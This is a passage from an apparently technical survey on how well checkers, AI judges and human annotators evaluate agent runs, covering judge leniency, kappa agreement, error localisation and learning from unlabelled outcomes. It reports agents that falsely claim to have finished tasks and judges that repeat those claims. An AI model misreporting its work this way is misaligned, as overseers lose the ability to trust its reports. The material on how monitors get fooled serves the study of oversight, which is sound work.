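|---|---|---|---|
| Combined checker | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Plain judge | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The three figures in each row imply that about a third of the runs succeeded and that the plain judge passed about a third of the failed ones. Its J is therefore about 0.5, compared with nearly 0.95 for the combined checker. Breaking the decision into small comparisons evidently helped a lot.

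However, the human labellers marked each run with the result the checker *should* have returned. The 0.98 therefore measures how well the checker follows its own rules, which allow only one correct set of changes per task. If the annotator's solution used the Chats app and the agent sent the same message through Messages, the run fails. A user who only wanted the message delivered might count that run as a success, but the 0.98 can't reflect such disagreements. *ARE* reduces the problem by having annotators write tasks with little ambiguity, which developers can't do with requests from real users.

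### Judges

A judge usually errs towards acceptance because much of what it reads is the agent's own account of the work. In one of Lù and colleagues' examples, an agent asked to buy a box of cereal put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge described the cereal as purchased. In another, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. More evidence doesn't always help: when Lù and colleagues gave a small judge both a screenshot and a text version of the page, its success labels were less reliable than with the screenshot alone.

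A model that hasn't been trained to judge coding runs can be heavily biased toward passing them. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, asked an untrained judge, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to assess 43,445 runs. It identified 51 of the 14,704 runs that had failed their tests. It passed most of the other failed runs, though about a tenth of all its answers were unreadable. Training on test results raised the share of failures it caught to 64%.

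Careful design can remove much of the leniency. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, report that two widely used judges of web tasks, WebVoyager and WebJudge, had false-positive rates of at least 45% and 22%. Their own judge had a rate between 1% and 8%. It writes its criteria from the request before it sees the run, so it can't fit them to what the agent did. It then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives them priority over the agent's claims. It agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. The new judge runs on a newer model than the standard versions of the other two, but Rosset and colleagues attribute the gain to the combined design choices.

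Judges can also be too harsh. In *PROBE* (2026), a judge deciding whether agents had broken a policy reported violations in 77% of 207 cases, while people found them in 20%. It flagged 121 of the 165 compliant cases and missed 4 of the 42 real violations. A judge told to look for violations may find too many. Rosset and colleagues saw a related fault in criteria written by language models, which often included requirements that the task never stated. Gupta and Joshi also cite a trained verifier for mathematics that passed 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge is lenient, and has to measure its errors on the question it will be used to answer.

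### Why repetition does not cancel the errors

Suppose an agent makes the same mistake in 20 separate attempts at a task. A weak test that misses the mistake passes all 20 attempts, and rerunning the test gives the same result. If the checker instead wrongly passed bad runs at random 15% of the time, it would still fail about 17 of the 20, so the labels taken together would show that the work was bad.

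More attempts don't fix this error either. If the agent writes a correct program 30% of the time and the wrong program that the check accepts 20% of the time, more attempts bring its measured success rate closer to 50%, although its true rate is 30%.

Yao and colleagues provide evidence that agents repeat each other's mistakes. In a reduced version of their audit, they closely examined at most three runs per task, then applied any test that exposed a fault to all the other runs of that task. On DeepSWE, they closely examined at most 339 runs but caught about 900 of the 1,240 that the full audit had rejected. Tests that a model wrote from the request, the existing tests and the reference fix, before it saw any runs, accounted for only about 170 of the 900. The rest of the difference between 339 and 900 came from tests that exposed a fault in one run and then caught the same fault in others.

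The cheap audit also shows how a strict test repeats its errors. The full audit did not confirm about half of the cheap audit's rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute this mainly to unclear requests, since a test for something the request only hinted at would reject one run after another for the same reason.

Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same prompt, although the prompt's difficulty may explain part of it. In general, n labels with correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent labels, so eight labels with a correlation of 0.53 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

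A judge may give different verdicts on the same run, so repeated readings average out some of its errors. They don't remove a misleading sentence from the record, and that sentence may cause other judges to make the same error. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes. Catching a recurring error requires a different kind of check, such as a new test that the reference fix passes or a person who looks at what the agent actually changed.

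## Errors of people and language models who label steps

A person who reads the run can catch an error that a test makes every time. But to train overseers that judge steps, someone must also mark where the run went wrong, perhaps among a hundred steps that mostly look reasonable.

### How a long run is annotated

Researchers first split the log into numbered steps, each with the agent's thought, its action and the environment's response. An annotator reads the task, the steps and often the final result, then marks a step and cites the evidence. At least one other person labels the same run separately. Another annotator or a majority vote settles disagreements, and the researchers usually discard whatever remains in dispute. Rahman and colleagues located the first mistakes in Traverse this way, with two annotators per run and a third for disagreements.

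Long runs are hard to label because a mistake may not become visible until many steps later. In *CUA-Recovery* (2026), Hu, Li and colleagues studied 619 failed runs of agents that operate a desktop computer. The first visible sign of trouble came a median of 17 steps after the mistake that caused it. In 60% of the failures that became visible, the sign appeared only in the last step. One agent, asked to repeat a user's usual lunch order, failed to open the order history at step 3 and carried on. The problem surfaced at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. An annotator who notices the problem there has to trace it back through 40 steps. Hu and colleagues had computed the correct value at every stage of their tasks in advance, so they could look for the first departure from it, but annotators of ordinary runs have no such record.

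Hindsight helps annotators find mistakes, but it can also lead them to blame sensible steps. The annotators of TrajErrBench, the benchmark that accompanies *TRAJDEBUG*, saw the full run, the true task specification and details of the failed tests. An annotator of the pylint run who had this information might blame the step where the agent chose the "wrong" function name. Some recorded failures contain no mistake. Zhou, Li and colleagues drew 60 runs recorded as failures for a study of error labels in *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for comparing agents on tasks with checkable answers. Six had correct or equivalent answers, and the researchers removed these runs before measuring agreement.

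Annotators may also lack the knowledge to recognise an error. In a pilot study for *TRAJDEBUG*, three computer-science undergraduates marked every faulty step in 50 failed runs. They were instructed not to fill gaps with their own knowledge of the task, and to mark an error only if they could cite explicit evidence, such as a broken instruction or a contradicted observation. This makes labels easier to reproduce. But if a step relies on a plausible but false assumption about a software library and nothing in the run contradicts it, the step counts as correct, even if a specialist would have spotted the error at once.

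### Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually defend their labels by reporting how often two annotators agreed. This percentage can mislead if one answer is much more common than the other. Zhou and colleagues had two people check 42 failed runs for 17 kinds of error, and the two agreed on 86.8% of the 714 yes-or-no decisions. But most kinds of error are absent from most runs, so two people who nearly always answered "no" would agree most of the time without noticing the same errors.

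*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of decisions on which the annotators agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same overall rate of "yes" answers but answered independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The published percentages are enough to reconstruct the approximate counts:

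| | Second annotator: error | Second annotator: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: error | 57 | 34 | 91 |
| First annotator: no error | 60 | 563 | 623 |
| Total | 117 | 597 | 714 |

The first annotator answered "yes" 12.7% of the time and the second 16.4%. By chance, both would say "yes" in 0.127 × 0.164 = 2.1% of decisions and "no" in 0.873 × 0.836 = 73.0%, so the agreement expected by chance is about 0.751. The observed agreement is 0.868, so kappa is (0.868 − 0.751) / (1 − 0.751) = 0.47.

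The table also shows that the annotators agreed less often on errors than the overall percentage suggests. At least one annotator saw an error in 151 decisions, and they agreed on only 57 of those. A person who never marked an error would have agreed with the first annotator 87.3% of the time, slightly more often than the second annotator did, but with a kappa of 0.

A language model that labelled the same runs agreed with the two human annotators 88.0% of the time on average (91.5% with one and 84.5% with the other), with a kappa of 0.54. It matched them slightly better than they matched each other, but that doesn't make it more accurate than they were, and these figures don't show which annotator was right. Kappa measures only agreement, so it goes up if the agent's confident summary misleads both annotators.

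Kappas for different kinds of question are also hard to compare. If annotators choose one step out of 120, they will rarely pick the same one by chance, so kappa is almost equal to the percentage of cases where they agree. On a yes-or-no question, they agree by chance more often, so the same kappa corresponds to a much higher percentage.

### Agreement on whether a run failed, and on where

Rahman and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contains a mistake and 0.73 on which step the mistake is in. These similar kappas correspond to different rates of agreement. Since 1,122 of the 2,518 runs have a marked mistake, the first corresponds to agreement on about 89% of runs. If the second covers only runs in which both annotators found a mistake, they chose the same step in roughly three quarters of those runs.

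Hu and colleagues had ten graduate students label their runs, and a second person relabelled 30% of the runs from three of the agents. Agreement (kappa) on whether the agent had completed the task ranged from 0.77 to 0.88. These figures support the pass/fail verdicts, but they don't show that the annotators' root-cause labels are reliable, because root-cause steps are harder to judge.

In TrajErrBench, agreement between annotators varied a lot with the kind of run. Three annotators per run had to find the earliest mistake responsible for the failure. Kappa (in a version for more than two annotators) was 0.91 on 400 customer-service runs, which average 29 steps, and 0.67 on 86 coding runs, which average 120. Judging an error's consequences seems to be harder than noticing the error. In the pilot study, kappa was 0.54 when annotators marked every faulty step and 0.38 when they had to say whether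 each error was later repaired, went on to affect the run or never mattered.

Language models do much worse than people at finding the step where a run goes wrong. Rahman and colleagues tested six models on Traverse. The best named the annotators' exact step in 26.8% of flawed software runs, 32.3% of flawed terminal runs and 63.2% of science runs, which average only ten steps. The models often came close. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9% of the software runs and was within three steps in 48.7%.

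The models that Rahman and colleagues tested had trouble both locating mistakes in software runs and deciding whether a run contained one. The researchers nevertheless conclude that detecting a failure is far easier than locating it. They base this on F1, a score out of 100 that rewards catching flawed runs and penalises false alarms. GPT-5.5 had the best F1 on software runs, 69.9, but a judge that flagged every run would have scored 67.5, because about half the runs were flawed. Converted to kappa, the scale used for people, GPT-5.5's agreement with the human labels is about 0.27.

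### Suggestions shown to the annotator

Reading every step takes a lot of work, so some teams have a model write a first version of the labels. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft an annotation for each of 1,184 failed terminal runs. Two people then independently reviewed each run along with its draft. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 depending on the label, which is very high for judgments such as the point after which a run could no longer recover. But both people had read the same draft, so the high kappa could reflect careful reading or a shared tendency to accept what the model had written.

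The TrajErrBench annotators saw suggestions from three models. On the coding runs, the final label matched GPT-5.4's suggestion 55.8% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6's 48.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 31.4%. The annotators didn't copy any single model, although they may often have picked one of the three suggested steps.

The same models were later evaluated on the benchmark without the details of the failing tests, and GPT-5.4 found the labelled step in only 10.5% of coding runs, down from 55.8%. Part of the drop must come from the missing details. Another part may come from annotators having followed suggestions they saw, and the published figures can't separate the two. Either way, an overseer trained on these labels has to reproduce judgments that people made with information it won't have.

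Zhou and colleagues offer some evidence that people resist a model's suggestions. Their annotators classified each step's purpose, such as planning or checking, rather than its correctness. They agreed with the model 76.0% of the time on average on 60 steps where its suggestion was hidden, and 67.2% of the time on 60 other steps where it was visible. If people had simply been accepting suggestions, agreement should have risen. The second set of steps may have been harder, though, so a proper test would show and hide suggestions at random for the same steps.

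Knowing which system produced a run could also sway an annotator, particularly when researchers evaluate their own system. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), Li, Paik and Sui hid that information from the two researchers who checked a model's labels on 185 runs.

### What happens to disputed runs

TrajErrBench reports a kappa of 0.67, calculated only on the 86 coding runs where at least two of the three annotators chose the same step. It excluded the other 24 of the 110 annotated runs, on which all three chose different steps.

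The published figures allow a rough correction for the 24 discarded runs. Among the 86 retained runs, pairs of annotators agreed 66.7% of the time on average, which would result if all three agreed on half the runs and two of three agreed on the rest. With the discarded runs included, pairs agreed about 52% of the time, and all three agreed on only 43 of 110 runs. Chance agreement on one step in 120 is tiny, so kappa for the full set would also be close to 0.52.

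Discarding the disputed runs is a reasonable way to give each test item a defensible answer. But it makes the test easier than the work an overseer will face, because it leaves only failures where people could agree on the mistake. The best method in *TRAJDEBUG* found the labelled step in 24.4% of the 86 runs, but its accuracy on the 24 discarded runs can't be measured because they have no agreed answer.

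In training data, the same filter removes ambiguous failures. An overseer trained only on failures where labelers agreed on one faulty step may learn to blame a single step every time. The discarded runs probably include many that went wrong gradually, which would make such failures rarer in the training data than in practice.

The pilot study instead counted a step as an error only if all three annotators marked it, and counted every other step as correct. This kept every run, but it labeled an error as correct if even one annotator missed it. These wrong labels fall systematically on subtle errors, so an overseer trained on them would learn to approve the steps that people find hardest to judge.

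Hu and colleagues went further and had experts edit the runs, repairing any unrelated mistakes before the root cause, so that each history given to an agent contained exactly one mistake. This helps measure whether an agent can recover from a known error. In the pilot study, however, ordinary failed runs had an average of 7.6 faulty steps, and agents later repaired most of those that didn't cause the failure.

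### Restarting agents from inside their failed runs

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the marked step caused the failure. Shen and colleagues tested whether marked steps caused failures by measuring prefix value (the agent's chance of success from a given point) just before and after the steps that judges had marked.

Shen and colleagues used two agents, which ran the same simple program with different open-weight Qwen models. The stronger agent succeeded in 68% of its attempts at 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the weaker one in 34%. For each agent, they took failed runs from tasks that the agent had solved in two to six of eight attempts. This left 47 failed runs from a pool of 21 tasks for the stronger agent, and 60 from a pool of 33 tasks for the weaker one.

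To measure a point in a run, they first recreated it by starting a fresh copy of the environment, executing the recorded commands again and comparing every output and changed file with the record. About a quarter of the runs didn't match, and they dropped these. They saved the state of the environment at regular intervals. From each saved state, the agent resumed its old conversation eight times, using only the steps left from its limit of 100. They used the task's tests to check whether each continuation succeeded.

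If the success rate fell by at least 0.25 between two neighbouring points, they tested points in between to locate the fall more precisely, then ran up to 32 continuations on either side of it. For each step a judge marked, they ran at least 16 continuations from just before it and 16 from just after. Testing one failed run took 331 continuations on average.

Four OpenAI models served as judges, using the prompt from Traverse. They gave 188 answers on the stronger agent's 47 runs, naming a step in 162 and reporting no mistake in 26. In 107 of the 162 answers that named a step (66%), the measured chance of success did not drop at that step. The judges named the *decisive step*, the one with the largest drop, in only 7 of the 188 answers. For the weaker agent, there was no drop at the named step in 63% of the answers that named one, and the judges named the decisive step in 14 of 240 answers.

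Some labels were early and others were late. On the stronger agent's runs, 67 came before the decisive drop and 88 came after it. Of those 88, 43 came after the run was practically lost, meaning that Shen and colleagues could say with 95% confidence that the remaining chance of success was below 15%.

The step that causes a failure can be easy to miss because it doesn't look like an error. In one failed task from the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent ran a file search at step 6 that led it to focus on the wrong class. Nine of 32 continuations from before that step succeeded, compared with none of 32 from after it. In the runs that Shen and colleagues read closely, the older judges tended to mark the faulty edit or failing test that came later, while the newest ones marked the step where the agent stated its wrong diagnosis.

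Reads made up 81% of the decisive steps and edits 6%, whereas 31% of the judges' labels fell on edits. Part of this mismatch follows from Traverse's definition of an error, which excludes passive reading. A step can also be decisive without being an error, as when a sensible search turns out badly. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against treating the labeled steps as causes, but it doesn't show that the judges were wrong about which steps were unsound.

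The measurements are also noisy. With 16 continuations on each side, a true fall from 0.3 to 0.2 would show no drop about a third of the time, and an unchanged value of 0.3 would show an apparent drop about 40% of the time. The figure of 66% could therefore be too high or too low. The rarity of large drops supports the conclusion better. Only four of the 95 distinct steps that the judges marked had a measured drop of 0.2 or more.

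The decisive step is even harder to measure. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure, it recovered the exact step in only 28% of repeats, largely because most of the failures were gradual and had several drops of similar size. Even a judge that always knew the true decisive step would have matched the measured one in only about 53 of 188 answers. The judges' seven matches should therefore be compared with 53 rather than 188, though they still fall far short. The judges did have some idea of where the runs went wrong. The steps within one step of the best judge's choice accounted for 16% of the total loss in a run, compared with 4% for a step chosen at random.

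People may do better, but the study has too little data to show whether they do. One person with a software background labelled 30 of the failed runs and 10 successful ones without knowing the outcomes. Measurements existed for only 10 of this person's labels, and 5 of those showed no drop. With so few measurements, the true share of labels with no drop could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters.

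The results also come from only a few software tasks and from two modest agents of one model family. A stronger agent might have recovered where these did not. The step limit affected the measurements too, because 31% of continuations by the stronger of the two agents and 58% of those by the weaker one ran out of steps.

The labels did not help in deciding when to restart an agent. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting at the measured best point would raise the stronger agent's expected success on these tasks from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step a judge labeled would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08, depending on the judge. Much of that loss comes from successful runs. The two newest judges each found a "mistake" in 8 of 10 successful runs, and restarting there discards a success.

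### How such labels can still train a good selector

Rahman and colleagues successfully trained an overseer on labels of this kind. Their verifier, Scout, has 4 billion parameters. To make its training data, they gave a larger model the human labels, had it explain every step, and kept only the explanations whose verdicts matched those labels. Scout first learned to imitate the explanations from 1,904 runs. It then wrote its own analyses and received reward for verdicts that matched the labels.

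In tests, Scout chose among several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, this raised success from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing from the same attempts, reached 84.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout raised success from 75.6% to 78.0%. The Terminal-Bench gain amounts to seven or eight tasks, so its size is uncertain, but Scout also beat the larger models on SWE-bench Verified.

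The two studies are compatible because choosing among finished runs doesn't require knowing where a run went wrong. If someone moved every mistake label in the failed runs ten steps later, a model trained on those labels would point to the wrong places. But the same runs would still be labeled as containing a mistake, which is enough for a selector. A selector can also use symptoms of a mistake, such as a failing test at step 50. That test comes too late for a controller to use in timing a restart, but it is a good reason to prefer another attempt.

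The data from Shen and colleagues fit this explanation. The table compares how often each labeller found a mistake in the stronger agent's failed and successful runs. Claude Opus 5.5 worked from the same pages as the human annotator.

| Labeller | Failed runs with a marked mistake | Successful runs with a marked mistake | Measured labels with no drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
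| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 12 |
| OpenAI o3 | 34 of 47 | 3 of 10 | 26 of 34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 of 47 | 4 of 10 | 21 of 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 |

Most of Claude's labels fell on steps where nothing was lost, but they separated failed runs from successful ones well. GPT-6.1 Sol placed its labels slightly better but separated the runs much worse. The exact rates mean little with only ten successful runs, but placing labels on the right steps and telling failed runs from successful ones are evidently different abilities.

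Traverse's human labels also correlate with outcomes. Annotators marked a mistake in 57% of the runs that failed and 30% of those that succeeded. Given one failed and one successful run, a selector that picked the run without a marked mistake, or picked at random when the labels were the same, would choose the successful run about 64% of the time. This figure pools runs from different tasks, so it may overstate how well the labels distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task.

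Scout's training strengthens this whole-run signal. Of the reward, 30% depends on the verdict on the whole run. The other 70% depends on the steps, but for a run without mistakes, Scout receives it only by labelling every step as correct, which is again a verdict on the whole run. Locating mistakes affects the reward only in flawed runs. When Scout chooses among attempts, it ranks them by its estimated probability that the whole run is correct and doesn't use the position of any mistake.

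The idea that Scout's gain comes mainly from this whole-run information is an inference that neither study tested. Shen and colleagues measured labels from other models on other agents' runs, not Scout's labels. Labels in roughly the right place might also help a model learn what bad work looks like, even if they miss the decisive step. Researchers could test the inference by moving each mistake label to a random step of the same run, retraining Scout and checking whether it still chose as well. They could also train the same small model on the same runs with outcome labels alone. If either version matched the original Scout, the effort of locating mistakes would have added little to Scout's ability to choose among runs.

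## Episodes with no outcome label

If an overseer is trained only on outcomes, annotators don't have to find the faulty step, but someone still has to know how each run turned out, and outside benchmarks usually nobody does. A developer can leave out the unlabelled runs, count them as failures or use substitute labels. Whether any of these works depends on why the labels are missing.

### Why outcomes go missing

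Episodes most often lack an outcome label because the user never replied. The user may have left because the code worked or because they gave up on the agent.

A run can also reach a limit on time, steps or text before the agent submits anything, which leaves no finished work to check. In other cases the infrastructure fails, for example when the container (the isolated environment the agent works in) doesn't start or the model provider has an outage.

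Finally, it may be unclear which part of the work produced a result. Wang, Chen and colleagues, who built the critic with 24 behavioural features, use a label called *code survival*, the share of the lines written in a segment that remain in the change a project finally accepts. To compute it, they have to link each commit (a saved set of changes) to the segment that made it. They accept a link only if the agent's tool output shows the commit being created, and they leave the segment unlabelled if the evidence is ambiguous. This rule avoids crediting the wrong segment, but leaves more segments unlabelled.

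### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians sort missing data into three cases, following Donald Rubin's 1976 work. The cases differ in what determines whether a run has a label.

| Case | Chance that a run has a label | Example | Can reweighting repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | The same for every run | A developer grades one run in twenty, chosen by lottery | No repair needed |
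| Missing at random | Depends only on what is recorded about the run | A developer grades half of the long runs and a tenth of the short ones | Yes |
| Missing not at random | Depends on the true outcome, even among runs with identical records | Users complain about bad work and ignore good work | Not from the records alone |

"Missing at random" is a misleading name because the labels can be spread very unevenly. Suppose an agent completes 800 short runs, of which 75% succeed, and 200 long runs, of which 30% succeed. The developer grades 80 short runs and finds 60 successes, then grades 100 long runs and finds 30. Half of the graded runs succeeded, but the true share across all runs is 66%. To correct this, the developer weights each graded run by one divided by its chance of being graded. Each graded short run counts as ten runs and each graded long run as two, which gives 60 × 10 + 30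 × 2 = 660 successes in 1,000 runs.

An overseer that takes length into account may not need the weights, because graded runs of any given length succeed at the same rate as all runs of that length. But it needs them if the chance that a run is graded depends on something the developer recorded but the overseer doesn't receive, such as which customer made the request.

Weighting can't correct for missing labels where the chance of a label is zero. For example, a segment in which the agent never commits anything has no survival label. The record shows whether the agent made a commit, but weighting also requires some labelled segments without a commit, and there are none.

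When labels are missing not at random, different success rates can fit the same data. Suppose 1,000 runs have similar records, and users praise 20 of them, complain about 20 and say nothing about the rest. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond, half of the runs succeeded. If dissatisfied users are four times as likely to respond, 800 succeeded. Determining which is right requires outside information, such as a follow-up on some of the runs that received no feedback.

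### When only successes are confirmed

Some feedback, such as a user's thanks, confirms a success, but its absence can follow either success or failure. Learning from such feedback is called *learning from positive and unlabelled data*, and Bekker and Davis (2018) survey the methods for it in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*. Their examples include medical records, which list the diseases a doctor has diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have. They point out that labels in this setting can't be missing completely at random in Rubin's sense, because every failure label is missing.

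The obvious shortcut is to count silence as failure and train as usual. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out what a model learns from such labels. Let x be the record of a run, let Y be 1 if it truly succeeded, and let S be 1 if someone confirmed the success. They assume that every success has the same chance, c, of being confirmed, whatever is in its record. Then:

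Pr(S = 1 | x) = Pr(Y = 1 and S = 1 | x)

= Pr(Y = 1 | x) × Pr(S = 1 | Y = 1, x)

= Pr(Y = 1 | x) × c

The first line holds because only successes are ever confirmed, and the last line uses the assumption. A model trained with silence as failure estimates Pr(S = 1 | x), the chance of a confirmed success, so dividing its output by c gives the chance of a success:

Pr(Y = 1 | x) = Pr(S = 1 | x) / c

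If users confirm one success in ten, a run that certainly succeeded should score 0.10, and the cut-off for "more likely than not" is 0.05 instead of 0.5. Dividing every score by 0.10 corrects for this, but a developer who only wants to rank runs doesn't need to do it because the order stays the same.

Using the scores as probabilities requires a value for c, which Elkan and Noto recommend estimating by averaging the model's scores over confirmed successes kept out of training. In a simulation with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, they labelled a fifth of the positives, so the true c was 0.2. Their estimate from 20 labelled examples was 0.193.

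That estimate also assumes that the record of every confirmed success shows with certainty that the run succeeded. This is doubtful for agents, and without it the expected score of a confirmed success is below c. Suppose c is 0.10 and, judging by their records alone, confirmed successes have an average 80% chance of having succeeded. Their average score will be 0.08, and dividing by 0.08 instead of 0.10 makes every estimated chance of success 25% too high. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, as Bekker and Davis explain, it is impossible to tell a low success rate from a low confirmation rate using the data alone. If 5% of runs are confirmed, half may have succeeded and users confirmed a tenth of those, or a tenth may have succeeded and users confirmed half.

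Elkan and Noto also use the result to weight the unconfirmed runs during training. Each one enters the data twice, once as a success and once as a failure, with weights that add up to one. The weight on success is the chance that the run succeeded given that nobody confirmed it. If c is 0.2, a run that had a 50% chance of success before anyone could respond gets a success weight of 0.44. This is only slightly below 0.5 because most successes go unconfirmed, so a missing confirmation is weak evidence of failure.

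### Easy tasks, hard tasks and silence

The assumption that all successes are equally likely to be confirmed often fails. For example, users may see at once that an easy task went well but rarely check a hard one.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 250 | 750 |
| True successes | 200 (80%) | 200 (26.7%) |
| Confirmed successes | 36 (18% of successes) | 4 (2% of successes) |
| Success rate if silence counts as failure | 14.4% | 0.53% |
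| The same, divided by the overall confirmation rate of 10% | 144% | 5.3% |
| The same, divided by each group's own confirmation rate | 80% | 26.7% |

Easy tasks are truly three times as likely to succeed as hard ones, but their successes are also nine times as likely to be confirmed, so counting unconfirmed episodes as failures makes easy tasks look 27 times as likely to succeed. Elkan and Noto's correction doesn't change this ratio, because it divides both rates by the same number, c. It does produce an impossible success rate of 144%, from which the developer can tell that the assumption of a single c is wrong. But if the developer estimates c as the highest score, an alternative that Elkan and Noto also discuss, the two rates become 100% and 3.7%, which look possible but are just as distorted.

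The harm depends on how the overseer is used. If all attempts at one task have the same chance of confirmation, the overseer can still learn to rank them correctly. But its comparisons between runs on different tasks become unreliable. A developer who kept the top-scoring quarter of these runs as training data would keep only runs on easy tasks and lose all 200 successes on hard ones.

In this example the overseer still puts the groups in the right order. Bekker and Davis describe a condition that guarantees this, namely that successes are less likely to be confirmed the more they resemble failures. If users instead took easy work for granted and responded to impressive results, the order could reverse. Swapping the two confirmation rates in the example makes hard tasks look three times as likely to succeed as easy ones.

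The remedy is to let the confirmation rate vary with the run. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, assume that the rate depends only on certain recorded attributes and estimate it together with the success rate. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, build the rate into the training objective and find that allowing for labeling bias improves the trained models even when the labeling process is unknown. When the rates are known, each of the four confirmed hard successes represents 50 successes, 49 of them among the silent runs. The developer therefore counts 4 × 50 = 200 successes and subtracts 4 × 49 = 196 from the 746 silent runs, which leaves the correct 550 failures. However, the estimate for all 750 runs now depends on four confirmations, so one more or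 one fewer would change it by 50 successes.

### Measuring errors without labelled failures

It may seem impossible to know how often an overseer wrongly passes failed runs if no failures are labelled. du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, show that the overall error rate can still be computed. Let π be the share of runs that truly succeed, and let FN and FP be the false-negative and false-positive rates of the overseer's own verdicts. Then:

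error = π × FN + (1 − π) × FP

share of runs passed = π × (1 − FN) + (1 − π) × FP

The unknown term, (1 − π) × FP, is in both lines, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

error = 2π × FN + share of runs passed − π

The developer can measure the overseer's false negative rate on the confirmed successes and its pass rate on all runs. If 40% of runs succeed, and the overseer passes 45% of all runs and rejects 10% of the confirmed successes, then at that rate it wrongly rejects 4% of all runs and correctly passes 36%. The remaining 9% that it passes are failures, so its error rate is 4% + 9% = 13%.

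To train an overseer to minimise this quantity, the confirmed successes must be representative of all successes. The loss function, which scores each answer during training, must also be symmetric, meaning that the penalties for calling a run a success and for calling it a failure add up to a constant. Du Plessis and colleagues tested this by training a model to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, with 90% of the unlabelled examples positive. With a common loss that isn't symmetric, the model called everything positive and had an error rate of 9.9%, compared with 1.8% with a symmetric loss.

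The developer must also know π. If they guess half the true value or less, missed successes carry no penalty, and the overseer does best by marking every run as failed. In the easy-and-hard example, the true success rate is 40%, so a developer who used the 4% of runs with a confirmed success as the estimate would guess low enough to cause this. According to du Plessis and colleagues, an accurate value of π matters most when successes are rare, as they are on hard agent tasks.

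A large neural network adds another problem because it can memorise the confirmed successes. The formula then subtracts too much, and the term for wrongly passed failures becomes negative, even though a real error rate cannot be negative. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, replace that term with zero whenever this happens. They tested the correction on telling even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. With the original formula, the network's error on new images ended up higher than it had been earlier in training. The corrected formula avoided this rise. The correction suits overseers because they are usually large networks trained with few confirmed successes. It still assumes that π is known and that the confirmed successes are representative.

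Neither formula corrects the bias between easy and hard tasks. An overseer that passes every easy run and fails every hard one would make 250 errors in 1,000 runs, an error rate of 25%. But 36 of the 40 confirmed successes are easy, so it appears to miss only 10% of successes, and the formula of du Plessis and colleagues gives an error rate of −7%. The version from Kiryo and colleagues gives 4%, which is also too low but no longer impossible, so the mistake is harder to notice.

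Another option is to train on successes alone. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network on 100 successful runs to predict how an agent's internal representations change from step to step. In a failed run, the network flags the steps that deviate most from its predictions. This located faulty steps better than prompting much larger models did. But the method starts from runs already known to have failed, so it doesn't supply the missing outcome label. And if most confirmed successes come from easy tasks, the network may flag sound but unusual steps on hard tasks as errors.

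### Timeouts and broken infrastructure

Developers often count a run that reaches a limit as a failure. Epoch AI does this when reporting results on the DeepSWE benchmark, but excludes errors caused by the infrastructure or the model's provider. This convention is reasonable for comparing agents under the same limits, where finishing in time is part of the task, but the resulting label is a poor measure of the quality of the work.

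Counting timeouts as failures exaggerates the link between length and failure in an overseer's training data. Every run that reaches the step limit is long, so nearly all of the longest runs are labeled failures, however good the work was. The overseer can then reduce its training error by scoring long runs lower. Length is partly a real sign of trouble. In CoderForge-Preview, a dataset of coding runs, Together AI found that failed runs took 18–28% more steps than successful ones.

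The exaggeration matters most when the limits change. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), agents could take at most 60 turns during training and 150 during evaluation. An overseer trained on the shorter runs would learn that an agent still working at turn 60 has failed, even though it might still solve the task under the longer limit.

*SWE-Master* (2026) shows how often timeout labels can be wrong. Early in this coding agent's reinforcement learning, about 20% of runs reached a limit. The researchers tested the code from those runs and found that 24.3% of them had solved the problem, or about 5% of all runs. In many of these runs, the agent had kept writing and revising its own tests instead of submitting.

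A common response is *masking*, which means leaving the affected runs out of the training update. The evidence on it is mixed:

- Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), a coding agent that happens to share its name with the benchmark, masked all runs that reached a limit. In a comparison on a smaller model, this prevented or delayed a collapse in training. The developers argue that an agent may stumble on a correct fix without knowing it, and that rewarding such runs also reinforces the aimless edits that follow.
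- In *SWE-Master*, the same kind of masking caused rewards to decline until training collapsed. Submitting whatever code existed at the cut-off, and giving half the usual reward if it passed the tests, kept training stable. The researchers attribute the difference from DeepSWE to their agent's extensive earlier training and harder tasks.
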